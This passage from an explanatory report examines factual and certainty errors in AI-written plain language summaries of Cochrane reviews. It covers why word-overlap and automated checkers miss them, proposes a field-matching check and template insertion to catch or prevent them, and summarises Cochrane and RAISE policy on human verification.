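Dropping "probably" from a moderate-certainty finding does no harm in this example because both ratings are above the threshold. A larger error, or a threshold between moderate and high, would change the choice. Understating the certainty does more harm here, with a net loss of 8 people per 1,000 compared with 1 for overstating it, but other values of b and c could reverse that.

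The more familiar worry is overstated certainty, which leads to treatment that the evidence doesn't justify. Understated certainty can also do harm. The verbs in ChatGPT-4o's lung cancer summary could lead a heavy smoker to refuse a scan that would probably reduce their risk of dying from the disease.

If the finding is about a harm, the consequences are reversed, and understating the certainty encourages unwarranted treatment. In Tang and colleagues' test, there was moderate-certainty evidence that a procedure raises the risk of stroke and death, but a model's summary made that evidence sound weak. A patient who believed the summary would be more likely to agree to the procedure.

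### Human errors, full reviews and actual harm

Human-written summaries blur these facts too. The plain language summary of the 2022 ivermectin review states that the reviewers are "quite certain" about the risk of people dying. This applies to outpatients, but the sentence doesn't say so, and the same summary states that nobody knows whether the drug affects deaths in hospital. The 2021 summary describes confidence in the evidence as very low, although the certainty for several outcomes was low rather than very low. Neither summary would be a perfect standard for judging an AI version.

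However, both give the correct search date and participant total, and a published summary has named authors who can correct it for all readers. One journal editor whom Yun and colleagues interviewed couldn't see how a model could be accountable in this way. When a chatbot makes a mistake in a summary for a patient, nobody else may see it, and the next patient may get a different mistake.

Clinicians can protect themselves by opening the full review, which gives the correct date and ratings and takes only a minute to check, but a summary that looks complete gives them less reason to do so. Professional training doesn't always protect them from bad AI advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI also gave visual explanations. Diagnosing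 a patient is a different task from reading a summary, and in several other studies AI help improved clinicians' diagnoses on average, so the study shows only that clinicians don't always catch an AI's errors.

There is much less evidence that AI-written summaries have harmed patients than that they contain errors. Yun and colleagues' experts did not describe any patient injured by such an error. The trials in Copenhagen, Galway and Split measured ratings, comprehension and intentions, not the treatment people later had, so they could not have detected an injury. A case would also be hard to recognise, because someone would have to keep the summary, compare it with the review and show that the false statement had changed the decision. For now, harm is inferred from how people respond to certainty ratings and how seldom they check sources, and the least supported step in that inference is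 that a mistaken belief leads to a different treatment.

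## Finding and preventing the errors

Anyone can find a wrong search date in a summary by checking it against the review. The scores that developers usually report for AI-written summaries detect this error much less reliably, because most of them measure shared wording.

### Why word overlap misses a wrong date

ROUGE-1, the simplest of the ROUGE scores, counts the words that a model's summary shares with a human one:

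ROUGE-1 = 2m / (a + b)

Here m is the number of shared words, and a and b are the lengths of the two texts. If the human summary has "The evidence is current to February 2016" and the model writes "February 2019", six of the seven words match and the sentence scores 12/14, or 0.86. The same error lowers the score of an otherwise identical 250-word summary by only 0.004.

The table shows what other changes to the same 250-word summary would do. The reworded sentence, "The reviewers looked for studies up to February 2016", is correct.

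| Change to the summary | ROUGE-1 | Is the new text accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | Yes |
| "Probably" dropped from one finding | 0.998 | No |
| 2016 becomes 2019 | 0.996 | No |
| Date sentence left out | 0.986 | Yes, but incomplete |
| Date sentence reworded | 0.984 | Yes |

The correct rewording gets the lowest score. Leaving the date out lowers the score more than three times as much as getting it wrong, so a developer who chooses the model with the highest score will tend to choose one that guesses. The low ROUGE-L of Flores and Cohan's best method is therefore less of a concern, because part of the drop came from leaving out unsupported facts that the human summaries also contained.

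### Expert ratings in FactPICO

Researchers have built other automatic measures that compare a summary with its source. In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected expert ratings of 345 plain language summaries to test whether these measures agree with experts. Three models from 2023, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca, had each summarised the same 115 abstracts.

Two fifth-year medical students rated how well each summary described the people in the trial, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes, and whether it reported the results correctly. A rating of 4 meant accurate, 3 vague or slightly wrong, 2 seriously wrong, and 1 missing. They also marked anything the model had added and judged whether it was true.

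| Model | Average rating (1 to 4) | Summaries with a false addition | Reading level compared with the abstract | Overlap with the abstract (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.53 | 7.0% | 0.6 grades harder | 0.479 |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 31.3% | 2.9 grades easier | 0.146 |
| Llama-2 | 3.00 | 38.3% | 2.9 grades easier | 0.136 |

Alpaca was the weakest writer of the three and got the best ratings because it mostly copied the abstract. GPT-4 and Llama-2 did the job a plain language summary is for, and made more mistakes doing it. (Joseph and colleagues at one point describe the 31.3% as a share of all additions, but it is exactly 36 out of 115 summaries, which fits the label in their table.)

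Some of the false additions were errors of certainty. One study tested whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama-2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", which presents the study's question as a finding and doesn't mention that the study was in rats.

Joseph and colleagues then compared the expert ratings with nine automatic ones using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4, prompted to rate the summaries, reached 0.475. The best purpose-built measure, QuestEval, reached 0.290, and three smaller language models stayed below 0.1. On the description of the people in the trial, which includes how many there were, no measure scored above 0.27.

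The measures worked better for comparing whole models, and most of them correctly ranked Alpaca first. So they can help a developer compare models, but an editor can't use them to find which of 20 summaries contains a wrong number. GPT-4 often gave high ratings to summaries that the experts had marked down, and some of its written explanations didn't mention critical errors.

FactPICO's sources were all abstracts about single trials. A trial has no search date and normally no GRADE rating, so two of the three errors could not occur in the form they take in Cochrane summaries. The number of participants was one of several things that determined the rating for the trial's population. FactPICO therefore has no error rate for any of the three facts, but it is useful history on how far to trust automatic measures.

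### PlainQAFact on Cochrane text

A newer checker comes closer. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) tested whether its checker could tell 200 human-written summaries, mainly from Cochrane, from versions in which GPT-4o had rewritten every sentence to make it false.

PlainQAFact works by asking questions. Take the sentence "The evidence is current to February 2019":

1. A small model classifies the sentence as either a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation.
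2. A language model picks out key phrases, such as "February 2019".
3. Another model writes a question to which the phrase is the answer, such as "What is the evidence current to?"
4. A further model looks for the answer in the abstract. For explanations it also searches medical textbooks and a clinical reference work.
5. The program scores how similar the two answers are in meaning, and averages the scores over the summary.

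The table gives each checker's AUROC for telling correct summaries from false ones. The last column comes from a separate set of summaries that seven language models wrote from 25 scientific articles. The false summaries in that set contain the models' own mistakes.

| Checker | Deliberately altered summaries | Models' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 75.7 |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 66.1 |
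| QAFactEval | 96.4 | 81.6 |
| AlignScore | 92.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| QuestEval | 70.1 | 86.4 |

The order almost reverses between the columns. You and Guo blame the second collection, with some reason, since it has only 33 false texts and its labels don't cover mistakes in sentences that simplify the source. The 99% confidence interval for PlainQAFact there runs from 48.8 to 82.1, so it may be no better than guessing or quite good. But the first column overstates how well all the checkers work, because a summary with every sentence altered is far easier to spot than one with a single wrong month. GPT-4o also had the advantage of judging alterations it made itself. You and Guo claim in their abstract that PlainQAFact consistently beats existing measures, but neither column supports that.

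These scores cover whole summaries, with no separate figures for dates, numbers or certainty. PlainQAFact's design suggests it may judge all three poorly. The summaries average about 14 sentences, so one completely false sentence can lower the average by only about 7% of the scale. "February 2016" and "February 2019" also score as close in meaning on the kind of similarity measure PlainQAFact uses. If the abstract has no search date, the textbooks won't have it either, so a correct date looks as unsupported as an invented one.

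That last problem is common. By You and Guo's count, 796 of the 2,740 human-written sentences (29%) had no counterpart in the abstract. Many of the sentences their annotators classed as added explanations were about methods or results, so a checker needs the full review, not a textbook, to confirm them.

A current model would probably do better than GPT-4o at this task, but it would still need to be tested on finding one wrong fact in an otherwise sound summary. Test material would be easy to make by changing a single date, count or verb in each of a set of Cochrane summaries.

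### Checking a summary against named fields

Dates, participant numbers and certainty ratings are few enough to check directly. The procedure below is a proposal, and its error rate has not been measured. A person can follow it with or without software.

1. Fill in a record from the full review, with a named field for the search date, the number of studies and the participant total. For each outcome, add the number of people analysed, the result and the certainty rating.
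2. Extract every date, every count and every certainty phrase from the summary, including bare verbs such as "reduces".
3. Match each one to a single named field. It is not enough that the number occurs somewhere in the review.
4. Compare each certainty phrase with the rating in its field, using Cochrane's wording table and accepting "likely" for "probably".
5. Flag anything that doesn't match, or has no field, for a person to settle.

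The earlier made-up review of breathing exercises for asthma can serve as a test. Suppose that its reviewers searched up to March 2024 and rated the evidence moderate for flare-ups and low for quality of life. A model writes:

"We found 3 trials with 500 adults. Breathing exercises reduce flare-ups: 24 in 100 people had one, compared with 30 in 100 who did no exercises. The exercises may also improve quality of life. This result comes from 450 people. The evidence is up to date to November 2024."

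| Phrase | Field | Value in the review | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 trials" | Number of studies | 3 | Match |
| "500 adults" | Participant total | 500 | Match |
| "reduce flare-ups" | Certainty, flare-ups | Moderate | Flag: should be "probably reduce" |
| "24 in 100", "30 in 100" | Result, flare-ups | 24 and 30 in 100 | Match |
| "may also improve quality of life" | Certainty, quality of life | Low | Match |
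| "450 people" | People analysed, flare-ups | 450 | Match, wrongly |
| "November 2024" | Search date | March 2024 | Flag |

The check finds two of the three errors. It misses the third because the sentence "This result comes from 450 people" doesn't name an outcome. Software that checks one sentence at a time finds 450 in the record, listed under flare-ups, and accepts the sentence. A reader will take the sentence to be about quality of life, for which the correct number is 310.

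One remedy is to work out what "this result" refers to before matching. A model might do this by rewriting each sentence so that it names its outcome, and the checker could then check the sentences one by one. This might work better than checking several sentences together, because You and Guo found that their checker did much worse on whole summaries than on single sentences, with an AUROC of 84.7 against 96.4.

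The procedure also misses other errors. If the summary swapped the two groups, giving 30 in 100 with the exercises and 24 without, both numbers would still match the record unless it had a separate field for each group. The procedure would have flagged "may reduce" in ChatGPT-4o's key message on lung cancer deaths, but not the recommendation to use CT screening, which contains no date, count or certainty phrase. It also doesn't detect omissions. To find those, the checker has to start from the record and confirm that the search date, the totals and the rating for each main outcome appear in the summary.

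The check will also raise false alarms. It would flag "Six fewer people in 100 had a flare-up" because 6 isn't in the record, even though the subtraction is correct. A person can clear such cases quickly, and catching a false date is worth a few of them.

The procedure resembles one that Joseph and colleagues tried, in which GPT-4 first extracted the key elements from the abstract and the summary and then compared them. They report that splitting the task helped, but it did so only very slightly. Spearman's correlation with the experts' average ratings rose from 0.619 to 0.633, and Kendall's tau didn't change. Here, a person can instead fill in the record from the review, so the check doesn't depend on the model reading the source correctly.

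### Preventing the errors

It would be better to prevent the errors than to find them afterwards. Three methods of prevention look promising for prompted models, and they are at very different stages.

**Supplying the full review** removes the most common reason for missing information, since the review contains the dates, participant numbers and certainty ratings. The plan for HIET-1 was to do this where possible, and the drafts still needed numerical corrections. The trial had no group of summaries made from abstracts alone, so it can't show whether the longer source helped. The full review may even make some errors more likely, because it has many more counts to confuse. The early version of ChatGPT that Tang and colleagues tested made more factual errors when it received more of the abstract.

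The tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on the rheumatology abstracts support letting the model write "not reported" when it can't find a fact, though neither involved whole Cochrane summaries. The reader still doesn't get the fact, so this method works best as a backup to giving the model the full review.

**Inserting the facts.** Here the model never generates the search date, the total or the certainty verb. It writes the text around a marked gap, and ordinary software fills the gap from a record of the review:

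"The evidence is up to date to [search date]."

"Breathing exercises [certainty verb for flare-ups] flare-ups."

If the record contains "March 2024" and "moderate", the software prints "March 2024" and "probably reduce". If a field is empty, it prints "not reported".

RevMan, Cochrane's software for writing reviews, already lets authors insert live results into the text. Linking plain language summaries to a database in the same way would also help when a review changes, since a new participant total would automatically replace the old one.

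Cochrane's *Data and tools* offers downloads of the raw data from its reviews in formats that software can read. These include overall estimates, the results and arms of each study, and risk-of-bias judgements, but the page doesn't list search dates or GRADE ratings. Judging by that list, participant numbers are the only one of the three facts that software could take from the downloads, and it might have to add up the total without counting anyone twice. For now, someone would have to enter the date and the ratings from the review itself.

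Insertion also has limits that better data wouldn't remove. A model can put the gap for the flare-up count after the sentence on quality of life, and the software will then print a correct number in the wrong place. Having the software produce the whole sentence for each outcome would prevent this, but the style would suffer somewhat. Some reviews also have more than one search date. The 2022 ivermectin review had one for large trials and another for smaller ones, so a field that holds only one date would cause the error it is meant to prevent. The model could also write an extra date outside the gaps, but a program can easily reject any draft with digits or month names there.

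| Method | What it should prevent | What can still go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review as the source | Guesses caused by a missing fact | Wrong count or wrong date chosen from many | Planned for HIET-1, effect not isolated |
| "Not reported" allowed | Guesses when the fact is still missing | Reader doesn't get the fact | Tested on questions and single-trial abstracts |
| Facts inserted by software | Any generated date, total or certainty verb | Right value in the wrong sentence; errors in the record | Proposal |

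Insertion is the most attractive of the three options for the search date, because the template already has a standard sentence with one gap in it. Certainty ratings are harder to insert because the verb has to fit the grammar of each sentence, including in translation.

Two methods have better evidence but apply to narrower cases. Cleaning the training text doesn't help someone using a chatbot that is already trained, and a detailed prompt probably helps mainly by reducing omissions.

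### What Cochrane and RAISE require

*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the policy for Cochrane and three other organisations that publish reviews. Authors may use AI, but they are accountable for the content of their review, including the decision to use AI and its effects. The company that makes the model is not accountable for any of this, and earlier Cochrane guidance rules out crediting an AI tool as an author.

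Authors must declare AI use that makes or suggests judgements, and the statement lists plain language summaries as an example. Help with spelling or grammar generally needs no declaration. Authors should name the tool, explain why they used it, and describe its limitations, any steps they took to verify its output, and any interests they have in it. They should also publish their prompts and the outputs where practical.

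The declaration has its own heading in Cochrane reviews. According to Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026), it became mandatory for reviews of treatments submitted from 5 January 2026 and for all other types from 4 May. The required details don't include how many errors the authors corrected. Adding that number would take almost no effort, and it would soon give Cochrane the error rate for unedited drafts, which the randomised trials didn't measure.

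The policy follows RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations that more than 30 authors from several organisations have developed since 2024. The fourth version, published in March 2026, sorts uses of AI into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair put text drafting in the category "human verification required". According to the definition Cochrane reproduces, this typically means that a person reads the entire output and corrects it where necessary, so spot checks would not be enough.

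Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, urges the same caution with every tool based on a large language model, because nobody understands well how these models work internally. In *Right tool, right job*, she tells authors to have a person verify the output or to validate the tool within their own review.

Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* reports that RAISE advises against letting AI interpret results or summarise across studies, but counts plain language summaries of finished human reviews among the most suitable tasks. Nested Knowledge sells AI software for reviews and presents this as its own reading of RAISE. The distinction is still sensible, because in a finished review people have already judged the certainty of the evidence and the model only has to report it.

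Under Cochrane's guidance on AI translation, editors do a similar check, correcting omissions, additions and fabrications and making sure that the wording matches GRADE. An editor could use much the same list to check a summary in English.

None of these documents sets an acceptable error rate for summaries. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no agreed threshold for any AI tool, so Cochrane had to choose its own for CESAR, a study that tests two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, on about 15 review updates. For data extraction, Flemyng gives a target of 2% major errors and a limit of 3%, above which the study stops using a tool. In September 2026, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later that year.

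Those limits would be too loose for summaries that nobody checks. Suppose that a summary contains 15 separate facts, such as the search date, the totals, and a count and a rating for each of six outcomes. If each fact has an independent 2% chance of a major error, the chance of at least one in the summary is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 0.26

About one summary in four would have a major error, and at 3% more than one in three would. Catching these errors depends mostly on the requirement that a person read everything.

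### How far human checking can be trusted

People who check these texts don't always agree. In FactPICO, the two raters' kappa was 0.47 on whether a summary reported the results correctly. FactPICO uses a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, so with four possible ratings, 0.47 means the raters chose the same rating about 60% of the time. They agreed about 67% of the time on the description of the people in the trial, even after practising and discussing earlier examples.

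They agreed much better on whether an addition was true than on what counted as an addition (kappa 0.86 versus 0.65). The 0.86 is for the 48 additions that both had marked, and corresponds to about 93% agreement if the choice was simply true or false.

Matching text to its source also takes some judgment. In a study by You and Guo, paid annotators with biomedical degrees linked each sentence of a summary to the abstract sentences it came from, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. Matching a phrase to a field in the checking procedure is the same kind of work.

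Dates and totals should be easier to check than these figures suggest, because a month either matches the review or doesn't. The FactPICO raters also had to decide how serious a fault was, and scores of 3 and 4 counted as a disagreement. Checking certainty wording is more like the raters' task, because two careful editors might well differ over whether "reduced" is acceptable when the next sentence gives the rating as moderate. The wording table helps only if both apply it strictly.

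Two checkers can agree and still be wrong, for example if both accept a plausible total without looking it up. A checklist that requires them to write down the review's value next to the summary's would make this mistake harder to make.

How long checking takes is less clear. Joseph and colleagues call their evaluation time-consuming but don't give a figure in minutes. They dropped one task, marking where each element appeared in the summary, to keep the workload manageable. Pitcher and colleagues took about five hours to write a summary from scratch, so checking has to take well under that to be worthwhile. A review author who already knows the search date and the ratings could probably check the three facts in a few minutes, while an outside editor would first have to find them. Flemyng tells authors that they can drop an AI tool if it slows their work.
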